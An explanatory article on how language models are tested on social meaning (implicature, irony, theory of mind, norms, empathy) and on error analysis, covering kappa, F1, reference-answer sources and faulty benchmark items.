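# Error analysis of language models that interpret social meaning

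## Social meaning and how models are tested on it

Social meaning is what words or behaviour convey about intentions, feelings, relationships, norms or the speaker, beyond their literal content. A guest who tells a host "it's a bit warm in here" is literally describing the temperature, but is probably asking the host to open a window. The indirect wording also reflects their relationship, because a hint lets the host do nothing without having to refuse, and someone who lived in the house would more likely have just opened the window. These inferences are uncertain, since the guest may only have been making conversation, and a host who took the remark as a complaint about the housekeeping would be reading too much into it.

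Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly process remarks of this kind, and researchers have built many tests of how well the models interpret them. Most of these tests report one aggregate score. In error analysis, researchers examine the individual wrong answers to find out what kinds there are, where they occur and what causes them.

### What the tests cover

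Much of the theory behind the tests goes back to the philosopher H. P. Grice, who coined the word "implicature". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* (2005) defines an implicature as something a speaker means, implies or suggests that is distinct from what the speaker says. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how hearers work out what is implied from what is said. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, which means giving enough information but not too much, saying what they believe to be true, keeping to the point and being clear. Suppose a driver says they are out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be useless if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver concludes that it is open and has petrol to sell, though the passer-by only said where it is. The host in the warm room can reason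 the same way.

Interpreting irony takes a further step, because the speaker means something close to the opposite of what they say. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts models in control of a simulated household robot. In one example, the robot has left a box in the walkway and a resident remarks that it has really made plenty of room. The right response is to move the box. For humour, the usual task is to pick the ending that completes a joke, as in *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a test in English and Chinese.

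Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people know, believe, want or feel, which may differ from the facts and from one's own view. In another LUDIUS example, one resident gets rid of a rotten apple while the other is out, and the other comes home and asks for it. To answer well, a model has to keep track of who saw what. Beliefs can also be nested, as in where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to five levels. Other tests use games instead of stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played games in which points depend on anticipating an opponent. In one of the games, GPT-5, a 2025 model, earned about as much as the human players.

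Tests of norms ask whether behaviour is appropriate. An item in *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) names a country, describes a man at a housewarming party who puts a gift on a table without unwrapping it, and asks whether that was acceptable, so the model has to know the custom. One set of episodes in LUDIUS instead supplies a Korean family's rules for the Lunar New Year and checks whether a robot follows them. Kim and colleagues then reversed some rules, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, and models that had passed under the original rules passed again in 56 of 57 cases. This is good evidence that these episodes measure obedience to a stated norm, but it is little evidence of whether a model would notice an unstated one.

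Emotional support is harder to test because the task is to write a good reply, and many different replies can be good. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compares nine models, including GPT-5, and reports that those that excel at perceiving emotion often fail to stay coherently empathetic through a conversation.

Finally, the way someone speaks suggests things about them. Sociolinguists often reserve the term "social meaning" for this. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) gives the example of "c u tonite" and "see you tonight", which carry the same message but create different impressions of the writer. People in the study guessed an average age of 33 for the writers of conventionally spelled tweets and 22 when the same tweets had an unconventional spelling.

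### Items and reference answers

A test consists of items, each with a situation or text, a question about it, and a reference answer. Researchers score the model's answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Reference answers come from quite different sources, and the meaning of a score depends on the source.

Sometimes the answer follows from the story, as when the text establishes who saw the cake being moved and the question is where Amy thinks it is. More often, people have to judge the answer. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PsycheMME*, wrote 1,000 questions about videos of social situations and kept only those that five researchers with a psychology background all approved. Requiring unanimity gives a clear answer key but removes situations that informed people disagree about, which are common in social life. Nguyen and Rosseel instead asked 217 British participants for ratings,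 about 22 for each tweet and attribute. They used the average rating as the reference, so no individual participant has to be right.

The choice between lay people and experts as the reference matters most where the judgement is subtle. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares models and crowdworkers with experts. The experts agreed with one another most on clear, observable behaviour and less on more subjective qualities. Wherever they agreed substantially, the models' judgements were closer to theirs than the crowdworkers' were. The same model answers could therefore score poorly against a lay reference and well against an expert one.

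Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that theories in Grice's tradition make assumptions about human speakers that fit predictive systems badly. That may well be true of how models work internally, but it matters less for the tests discussed here, because they are about how people would take a remark, and people are the only available authority on that.

Comparisons between model and human scores need more care than they usually get. In the belief study by You and colleagues, participants could not reread the stories while answering, whereas the text stays in a model's input throughout. Nguyen and Rosseel compare the average of about twenty runs of a model with the average of about twenty people. Averaging reduces noise, so a model's averaged answers can correlate better with the group average than a typical person's answers do, even if the model is no better a judge.

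An item can also fail to test the skill it is labeled as testing. You et al. examined the 120 hardest questions in Hi-ToM, an earlier test of nested beliefs, which all ask about four levels of belief. Only three had a separate story event behind each level. In 85% of the questions, the correct answer matched either the answer to a question about fewer levels or the object's real location, so a respondent could be right without following the chain of beliefs.

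### Choosing an answer or writing one

In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from a list. Scoring is exact and easy, and the wrong options, called distractors, can each represent one kind of misreading, so wrong answers are already labeled by type. However, the list also gives the model information about the answer. Hu and colleagues ran a control in which models received the questions, most of them multiple-choice, without the videos. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, still scored 64%, against 77% with the full material, so most of its score did not depend on the videos.

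A free-text item asks the model to answer in its own words, which is closer to ordinary use and shows whether the model comes up with the right reading unprompted. The two formats can rank models differently. On PsycheMME's questions about what a person in the video needs, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 have almost the same overall score, but Gemini scores higher on the multiple-choice questions and Claude on the free-text ones. Of the 35 free-text questions, Gemini answered 30 at least partly right and Claude 31, but Gemini earned full marks on only 10, compared with 24 for Claude. Gemini had usually identified part of the need and left out the rest. Multiple-choice questions make such omissions hard to detect because the complete answer is one of the options.

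Free-text answers have to be judged, though, and at this scale the judge is usually another model. That model is also interpreting the answers, so researchers have to check its verdicts against human ones.

### Accuracy, average absolute error and kappa

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the reference answer. It suits questions with one right answer and needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

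Many social judgements are matters of degree. The usual measure for these is the average absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's rating and the reference rating, regardless of whether the model's rating was too high or too low. Suppose people rate how acceptable three actions are on a scale from 1 to 7, with averages of 6, 2 and 5, and a model answers 5, 4 and 5. The distances are 1, 2 and 0, so the average absolute error is 1. This number does not show that the model was too strict about the first action and too lenient about the second.

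A model can get the direction of a social effect right and still be far off on its size. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) used an experiment in which a speaker tells an insurance agent or a friend that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". People found the precise speaker more competent, especially when the listener was the insurance agent. Three models reproduced the direction of all ten effects in the human data. But when given the same instructions as people, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced effects that differed from the human ones by an average of about 150% of the human effects' size, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o mini.

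Kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, two raters each sort the same 100 replies into supportive and unsupportive, and they agree on 80. The first calls 60 replies supportive and the second calls 70 supportive. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, both would have said "supportive" in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases and "unsupportive" in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so they would have agreed by chance in 54% of cases. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

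Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. If 90 of 100 actions in a test are acceptable, a model that always answers "acceptable" has an accuracy of 90% but a kappa of 0. In LUDIUS, the model that judges the robot's replies agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of the points checked, with a kappa of about 0.8. The annotators agreed with one another equally well, so the judge is usable, though about one in ten of its verdicts remains open to dispute.

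### Where the strongest models stand

The best models of 2026 do very well on implied meaning. Cao and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash outscored a group of ten native speakers on English humour, irony and indirect replies taken from a sitcom. In LUDIUS (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5% of episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0%.

The same tests show that models handle some kinds of social meaning much better than others. In LUDIUS, the best models from six developers averaged a pass rate of about 88% on implied meaning and 66% on theory of mind, where individual models ranged from 27% to 87%. GPT-6 Astra passed 92% of the episodes with an older married couple and 77% of those that involve several people with competing wishes. In PsycheMME, the hardest judgement for all 17 models was when to speak and when to hold back, and the best model got two thirds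 of those questions right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92% of You and colleagues' simplest belief questions and 32.5% of those with four levels. People also found the four-level questions very hard, so that result is not evidence of a weakness specific to AI.

### What error analysis adds

An aggregate score doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a model makes. In AwarenessBench, which covers self-knowledge as well as social abilities, the best model scored 66.8 and a group of engineers scored 66.7, but these scores don't show whether they had trouble with the same things. Aggregate scores also count correct answers reached for bad reasons. Hu and colleagues asked models to explain their answers about when to speak. For 283 of the 569 correct answers, the evidence in the video only weakly supported the explanation or contradicted it.

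Literal reading and over-reading are opposite errors. In a literal reading, the model takes words at face value when the speaker meant more, like a host who answers the guest by reading out the thermostat. In an over-reading, it finds a motive, feeling or hidden message that the evidence does not support, like a host who apologises for the state of the house. Each counts as one wrong answer in an accuracy score, even though a correction for one could easily make the other worse.

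A model's errors may be concentrated in one skill, answer format, language or group of speakers, and sometimes in one wording. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes models that solve standard belief tasks but fail when the phrasing changes slightly. Much of that evidence comes from older models, but the check is easy to run and worth repeating on new ones.

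Neither answer explains why the model failed, and the obvious explanation can be wrong. A study by You and colleagues traced many errors on nested beliefs to models using evidence for a shallower question. For example, when asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, a model may answer with where Amy thinks it is. This failure to follow the chain of beliefs would produce the same scores as not understanding belief at all. In LUDIUS, failures sometimes had a non-social cause. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attempted a suitable response in 61% of the episodes with the married couple but passed 27%. It often wrote a reply without issuing the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents heard nothing.

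## What agreement with experts leaves out

Suppose experts read 100 replies to people in distress and judge 10 of them dismissive. Three models then try to pick out the dismissive ones. Model A never flags any. Model B finds 8 of the 10 and also flags 8 harmless replies. Model C finds 4 and flags no harmless ones.

| Model | Dismissive replies found | False alarms | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
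| A | 0 of 10 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 8 | 90% | 0.56 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 0 | 94% | 0.55 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy and fail in opposite ways, but their kappas differ. Model A's kappa is 0, as it is for any model that always gives the same answer. For model B, chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.772, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or about 0.56.

But models B and C have nearly the same kappa. A support service that screens replies with B will spend half its checking time on false alarms, while one that uses C will miss most of the dismissive replies.

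### Near-expert agreement, with an exception

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, is a careful study that shows how much an overall figure can hide. The researchers took 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four collections, in which one person describes a personal difficulty and another tries to help. Each collection has its own rating scheme, and the four schemes have 21 components in total. Some components are easy to observe, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice, while others call for more judgement, such as whether the reply would make the person feel accepted.

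Three communication experts, all co-authors of the study, rated every conversation. The researchers compared their ratings with those of crowdworkers and of three models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main prompt contained guidance on empathic communication and three examples with expert scores. The ratings use scales of three, five or seven points, so the researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. On a five-point scale, confusing a 1 with a 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2.

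Gemini, the model in the main analysis, had a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts, whose median agreement with one another was 0.58. The researchers took the experts' median as the threshold for high agreement, and Gemini passed it on 15 of the 21 components. Crowdworkers had a median of 0.33 and passed on one. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 11 February 2026. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reports that models judge empathy "almost as well as human experts". The figures here are from the preprint.

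The exception is the "Dismissing Emotions" component, which measures how far the supporter dismissed the other person's feelings. Gemini's kappa with the experts was 0.17, while the three pairs of experts reached 0.35, 0.49 and 0.51. In the supplement, which covers all three models with two styles of prompt, none of the six combinations got above 0.14. The exact values are uncertain because they rest on 50 conversations, and Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, warn that weighted kappa is unstable for rare behaviours. The six results also share those 50 conversations, so they aren't independent. Even so, nothing in them suggests that another model or prompt of that generation would have done much better.

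The supplement also weakens the overall result. Its figures for Gemini with the same style of prompt have a median of 0.53, and only 5 of the 21 components reach the threshold. The researchers do not explain the difference. The count of 15 is also less impressive than it looks, because 7 of the 15 belong to a single scheme, which has separate ratings for whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The experts' ratings in this scheme overlapped heavily, and for eight of its nine components, ratings on the other components account for more than 90% of the variation.

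The weak component matters because researchers rely on it. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score 2,904 conversations in which people practised giving support. By these scores, feedback from an AI coach reduced the dismissal of emotions by 0.43 standard deviations. The paper cites the earlier study for the reliability of its scoring, but GPT-4o's kappas for this component in that study were 0.11 and 0.05. Random scoring errors are unlikely to create such a clear difference between randomly assigned groups, so the coaching probably did change something, but we can be less confident that an expert would call what changed dismissiveness.

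Agreement has been similarly uneven in other attempts to validate model judges. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models judged replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with a human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. On single criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion or stigmatises the user, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

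*SycoEval-EM* (2026) contains a real counterpart of model A. It tests whether models give in to pressure in simulated emergency-care conversations, and two physicians checked 95 conversations against the majority vote of three judge models. On whether the model had given in, the vote agreed almost perfectly with each physician (kappas of 0.96 and 0.94). However, two of the three judges never used the category "avoidance", so they outvoted the third whenever it did. As a result, the panel found no avoidance and counted more "appropriate rejections" than either physician did. *SycoEval-EM* argues that its main findings stand regardless. That is true of how often models gave in, but the panel's account of how they resisted is wrong.

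### Why F1 hid the problem

Many studies of model judges report F1 instead of kappa. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of the real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Model B has a precision of 8/16 and a recall of 8/10, which gives an F1 of 0.62. If the researchers calculate F1 for "not dismissive" instead, model B gets 0.94, and model A, which never detects dismissiveness, gets 0.95. When one category is much more common than the others, a high F1 can come almost entirely from the common one. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* reports this problem for "Emotional Reactions", the component that covers whether the supporter expresses warmth or concern.

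On a rating scale, F1 also treats a near miss as a complete miss. If an expert rates a reply 6 out of 7, a model that rates it 5 scores no better than one that rates it 1. Scales with more points allow more near misses and make lucky matches less likely. The experts' own F1 averaged 63.9 out of 100 on the three-point scheme and 32.0 on the seven-point scheme, but by kappa they agreed better on the seven-point scheme, with a mean of 0.60 against 0.46.

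Researchers can avoid near misses by turning the scale into a yes-or-no question, but the result then depends on the cut-off. In one comparison between expert and crowd ratings, the F1 for "Accepted" ranged from 45 to 94.7 across cut-offs. Every component of that scheme could reach 100 with a suitable choice. For example, if nobody used the lowest rating, a cut-off just above it produces perfect agreement.

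### An uneven comparison

Kappa avoids these problems, but the way the study applied it favoured the model. The researchers compared the experts with one another in pairs, but compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings. A median reduces the effect of any one expert's quirks, which makes it easier to agree with than a single expert's ratings.

Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Any two of them will agree 68% of the time. The majority of the three will be right about 90% of the time, and a fourth person who is just as accurate as each expert will agree with that majority 74% of the time. Comparing that 74% with the 68% agreement between experts would make the fourth person look better than they are.

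Chi and colleagues caution against reading their own results on endorsement as a win for the models. A reply endorses when it agrees with the user's view of what happened or of who was in the wrong. Two experts agreed with each other on endorsement with a kappa of 0.40, while two models agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. Comparing the model with each expert separately is a fairer test. The supplement to the empathy study may do this, which would explain its lower figures. On dismissing emotions, Gemini scored only 0.17 even with the advantage of being compared with the experts' median.

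The study's worked examples don't explain that score. The researchers picked conversations in which experts disagreed with one another or with crowdworkers, then read the raters' explanations to understand why. In one conversation, the supporter writes, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it turns one person's bad experience into something that happens to everybody. Four crowdworkers put the same reply in four different categories, including validating emotions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

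That is useful to know about crowdworkers, but the researchers did not look for conversations in which Gemini and the experts differed, and in both examples in the main text Gemini agreed with the experts. The study also doesn't report how many of Gemini's errors on dismissal were misses and how many were false alarms, so a reader can't tell whether Gemini resembles model A, B or C. The ratings are public and there are only 50 conversations, so somebody could probably work this out in a day.

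Chi and colleagues report more of what a reader needs. Their raters first decide whether a behaviour is present and only then how strong it is, which separates missed behaviours from disagreements about degree. By majority vote, lay raters found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. Where both experts saw none, the lay raters agreed 86% of the time. Their errors therefore leaned towards missing endorsement, as model C's do with dismissal, so anyone using lay raters to audit a chatbot would know to check for missed endorsement.

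### The people who asked for support

For six components, the empathy study also included ratings from the support-seekers, the people who had described their troubles and received the replies. Crowdworkers agreed with them more than experts did, with median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11 respectively. The researchers suspect that this similarity is artificial because support-seekers and crowdworkers both rate generously, perhaps because it seems polite. The support-seekers did mostly use the top three points of the seven-point scale.

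That explanation is plausible, and weighted kappa may exaggerate the gap. If the experts ranked the replies as the seekers did but rated each one two points lower, kappa would fall even though both groups agreed on which replies were better. A correlation would help settle this because it ignores a constant difference.

Still, 0.11 is low enough to change what near-expert agreement means. A model that matches the experts can tell whether a reply follows the recommendations of communication research, but the experts' ratings are weak evidence of whether the reply made its recipient feel understood. The recipients' ratings also miss things. The lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues found replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those written in the role of a therapist, although the friend's replies endorsed the user's view more and offered fewer alternatives to it.

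### Thick description

Some scholars think the problem is the use of numbers itself. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, argue that counting behaviour requires standardising it, which removes the context that gave it meaning. They build on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's work on thin and thick description. A thin description records what people observably did, while a thick description also explains what the act meant to the people involved, given their customs and the occasion.

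The main example is the Kula ring, a ritual exchange in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger of these trades could be accurate and still make the exchange look pointless. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski explained the ritual by describing how the objects stood for achievement and social standing.

The argument also applies to emotional support. Suppose someone says "he wouldn't want you to be sad" to a person whose father has just died. A colleague on the way to a meeting may say this to close the subject, while a sister who is also grieving may say it to try to share the loss. An expert could reasonably rate the first as dismissive and the second as kind. A model that calls both dismissive is responding to the phrase regardless of who said it, but an accuracy score would record only one wrong answer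 out of two. Counting endorsements has a similar limitation. Chi and colleagues point out that agreeing with users about who wronged them can be right when someone really has treated them unfairly, and a count of endorsements doesn't separate those cases from the rest.

*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the design of tests. Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation. One of its central ideas is that readers go back and forth between a part and the whole, revising their understanding of each in light of the other. Kommers and colleagues stress that meaning depends on the situation, that several interpretations can be valid at once, and that ambiguity is sometimes worth keeping. Most benchmarks are designed as if good answers converge on a single solution. Kommers and colleagues would prefer tests that researchers revise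 repeatedly, that involve people as well as machines, and that examine the cultural context along with the model's output.

The point about several valid readings applies to the empathy study, where agreement between pairs of experts on dismissal was only 0.35 to 0.51. The median rating of some replies is therefore probably a compromise between defensible readings. The point is weaker in clear cases. Telling a grieving person to get over it is dismissive on nearly any reading, and a model that does not rate it as dismissive has made a mistake.

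A thick description can also be a misreading. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* proposes using language models to produce thick descriptions on a large scale, with human coders checking some of them. A model that misses dismissal when it gives a rating may well miss it when it writes a paragraph, and a fluent paragraph takes longer to check than a number.

### When a score is enough

Defenders of scores can fairly reply that the researchers found the weakness on dismissal by calculating kappa for each component separately. Close reading did not prevent mistakes by the crowdworkers, many of whom still saw validation in the dismissive replies after reading them and explaining their ratings.

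Hand-picked failures can also mislead. Over 10,000 conversations, a model that fails 1% of the time produces 100 failures, and one that fails 20% of the time produces 2,000. A critic with room for five examples can make the two models look equally bad. This can happen without dishonesty, since the strangest failures are also the easiest to remember. In *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026) explain that a single case proves that something occurs at least once, while a claim about how a model behaves in general needs repeatable measurements. They treat single cases and measurement as complementary, and their metric starts with people interpreting texts closely and ends in a score.

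Researchers can also check a score against people's choices, as Kumar and colleagues did in the coaching study. They showed 150 people pairs of practice conversations and asked which one would make someone with a problem feel more heard. When GPT-4o's overall scores differed by 1 point, people chose the higher-scored conversation 51% of the time, which is about chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the scores differed by 5 points, and 93% at 10 points. The overall score is therefore a good guide when the difference is large but useless when it is very small. None of the six component scores on its own significantly predicted people's agreement with the model, so this check supports the overall score much more than the component scores.

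An aggregate score is enough when a decision depends only on the total. A team comparing two coaching methods can choose the one that produces better conversations without reading individual errors, provided the gap is large. The same is true of a routine check that a new version of a model hasn't become worse overall. In both cases, the different kinds of error must be about equally serious, and someone must have validated the score on material similar to what the team will use it on.

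An alarm for dismissive replies in a support service is likely to fail both conditions, because missing a dismissive reply is usually worse than checking a harmless one, and good agreement on advice-giving is not evidence of good agreement on dismissal. A total is also not enough if the errors might fall mainly on one group of speakers, or if several models might share them. If models share errors, a second model's agreement gives little reassurance.

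## Deciding which mismatches are errors

Suppose a test item describes a guest who tells her host "it's a bit warm in here", and models must say what she wants. The reference answer is that she wants him to open a window. One model answers that she would like him to let in some air through the window, another that she wants him to turn the heating down, and a third that she is telling him the temperature. A strict scorer marks all three answers wrong.

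Only the answer about the temperature is a misreading. Letting in air through the window restates the reference answer. Turning the heating down is an equally good reading, since nothing in the remark favours the window over the radiator. The item itself can also be faulty. If the story mentions that every window is already open, the reference answer is wrong, and a model that answers "switch on the fan" loses a point even though its answer fits the story.

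An answer that differs from the reference answer is therefore a mismatch, and it counts as an error only after someone has ruled out the other three explanations.

### Thirty-seven mismatches in privacy policies

Chanenson, Pickering and Apthorpe (2023), in *Automating Governing Knowledge Commons and Contextual Integrity (GKC-CI) Privacy Policy Annotations*, trained models to mark up privacy policies. The models had to copy out the words in a sentence that named, for example, who receives the data or what they want it for. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, had an accuracy of 90.65%. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the human annotator's text exactly.

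Two coders then independently sorted 37 mismatches in which both the annotator and the model had marked some text, with a kappa of 0.87. In 19 cases (51%), the two answers meant the same thing, and some differed only by an article or an adjective. In 9 cases, the human label was wrong. For example, one annotator marked "trusted companies" as the recipient but left out the words specifying which companies. The other 9 cases were true model errors, mostly answers that omitted words needed for the meaning.

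The model is long out of date, and exact matching is very strict scoring. The 37 cases were a small part of the roughly 860 wrong answers, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. But the example shows how a fault that barely affects a score can distort an error analysis. Reclassifying 28 of 9,252 answers raises accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but it removes three quarters of the cases that the coders would otherwise have had to explain as model failures.

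### Faults in the item

Tests of social meaning contain many faulty items. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, audited three widely used tests and found duplicated items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers. De Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*, checked IntentBench, a test about videos of social situations, and removed 192 of its 2,689 questions as broken. Some had reference answers such as "this is a test" or "I do not speak Spanish". Others offered both "Yes" and "Yes" followed by a reason as options. To make IntentBench harder, easy distractors had been replaced with correct answers to other questions about the same video, and some of the replacements were also correct answers to the new question.

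Removing the 192 broken questions raised the accuracy of HumanOmniV2, a model trained for this kind of task, from 68.9% to 71.8%. Those figures imply that about 130 of its roughly 840 mismatches were on broken questions, so about one in six of its apparent errors was due to the test. The model also got about 60 of the broken questions right, which is close to what guessing would produce. Reviewing only the mismatches would have left those points in its score.

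Scoring can also cause a mismatch, as when an automatic scorer rejects a correct answer because of its format. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists this problem alongside ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys.

### A sorting procedure

Two readers can sort most mismatches in four steps:

1. Both readers answer the item without seeing the reference answer or the model's answer. If they can't answer it, find more than one option correct where the item allows one, or agree that the reference answer is wrong, they record a fault and remove the item for every respondent.
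2. They compare the model's answer with the reference answer and ask whether one could be true while the other was false. If not, the answers are the same and the mismatch becomes a match.
3. If the answers do differ, one reader writes a one-sentence case for each, pointing to evidence in the item. The other reader judges both cases without knowing which answer came from the model. If both hold up, the model's answer is an equally good reading.
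4. If only the case for the reference answer holds up, the mismatch is a misreading. Cases that the readers cannot settle go in a separate pile, and the analysts publish the error count with and without them.

The use of written explanations comes from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which used them to separate annotators' mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence was true, false or undecided given the first, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, each annotator judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

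In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper insert can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the second sentence false because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected that reasoning because a low minimum does not rule out a high maximum. Two colleagues accepted the original reasoning. The error rate therefore depends on who judges the labels. The annotators later found errors in 37.6% of the items, while their colleagues found errors in 51.6%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose items that people were known to disagree about. Much of the disagreement was real, since an average of 1.5 labels per item remained even after the annotators withdrew their mistakes.

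Reviewing only the mismatches biases the analysis, because every reclassified answer makes the model look better. Readers should also put a sample of the matching answers through the same steps. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 Arabic test items, and acknowledges that the method misses faults in items that every model answers correctly. Translation can add further faults by changing which answer is correct. If the analysis compares models with people, readers should review the people's wrong answers in the same way.

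### Who supplies the reference answer

Whether a mismatch is an error also depends on who gave the reference answer. Suppose a man tells a colleague that she looks tired. He meant to show concern, but she is hurt. He is the best authority on what he meant, but he can't settle whether the remark was tactless.

| Source of the reference answer | Authority on | Not an authority on |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Whether an interpretation or reply meets the standards of their field | How the people involved felt |
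| Lay majority | How most people in that population would take a remark | What this speaker intended |
| Full spread of human answers | How far people agree, and which other readings they find natural | Which reading is right |
| The person who spoke | What they meant or felt, as far as they are aware of it | How the remark came across |

In the empathy study, the people who sought support often rated replies differently from the experts. The wording of a test item should decide whose judgment counts as correct. An item that asks "What did he mean?" should be scored against the speaker's own answer, and one that asks "How would most people take this?" against the public's. Many tests ask what the speaker meant but score the response against how most people take the remark. When the story is invented, there is no speaker to ask, so the author's intention counts only if the text contains enough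 evidence to infer it.

Onlookers' readings of a message can differ widely from what the speaker reports expressing. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to submit their own posts, 729 in all, and mark the emotions they had expressed. Outside annotators and five models from 2023 and 2024 then labeled the same posts. Kappa with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models did better on average, with an F1 of 0.40 against 0.32 for annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the writer. Precision was 0.38 for both, so the models found more of the emotions that writers reported, but their labels were no more likely to be correct. If the annotators' majority label had been the reference, a model's correct reading of the writer could have been counted as an error.

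### What users were thinking

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected speakers' own accounts on a much larger scale. They recruited 1,058 people, who each brought two everyday tasks to a chatbot running on one of 20 models. Participants could attach private notes as they chatted, saying why they sent a message or how they reacted to a reply. They wrote 10,174 notes across 2,155 conversations.

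The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, three frontier models of the time, to infer these thoughts from the conversations. To infer a reason, the model received everything up to the message in question. To infer a reaction, it also received the user's next message if there was one. A different model rated how well each guess matched the user's note on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means that the guess captured something but missed the core.

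| Model | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

These scores are low partly because users left much of what they were thinking out of their messages. The researchers had a model rate how well those messages expressed the users' thoughts, and the averages were 3.22 out of 5 for reasons and 2.00 for reactions. No reader could have recovered all of the missing thoughts from the transcripts. To know how much of the shortfall comes from misreading by the models, we would need to know how well other people do with the same transcripts.

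Jin and colleagues publish four failures, all with a score of 1, and find two patterns in them. When inferring reasons, models focused on the latest topic and missed the underlying motive. One user had asked how to start a motorcycle and what the switches do, then wrote "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 took this to be asking whether the licence requires knowing the switches, but the user's note was about staying safe and not getting arrested. Another user, who was getting help with a crowded schedule, added that people at home interrupted to ask for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that the user wanted advice on interruptions. In their note, the user explained that a solution felt close and that mentioning another obstacle would make the plan more personal.

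When inferring reactions, models mistook the content of the user's next message for a feeling about the previous reply. One user answered a meal suggestion with "I don't currently have a microwave. Any other suggestions?" GPT-5.4 inferred partial dissatisfaction, but the note contained praise for the answer's detail. In the remaining case, a user asked for a three-day gym programme, received nutrition advice as well, and then asked for a five-day diet. Gemini inferred satisfaction, but the note contained a complaint about the unrequested advice.

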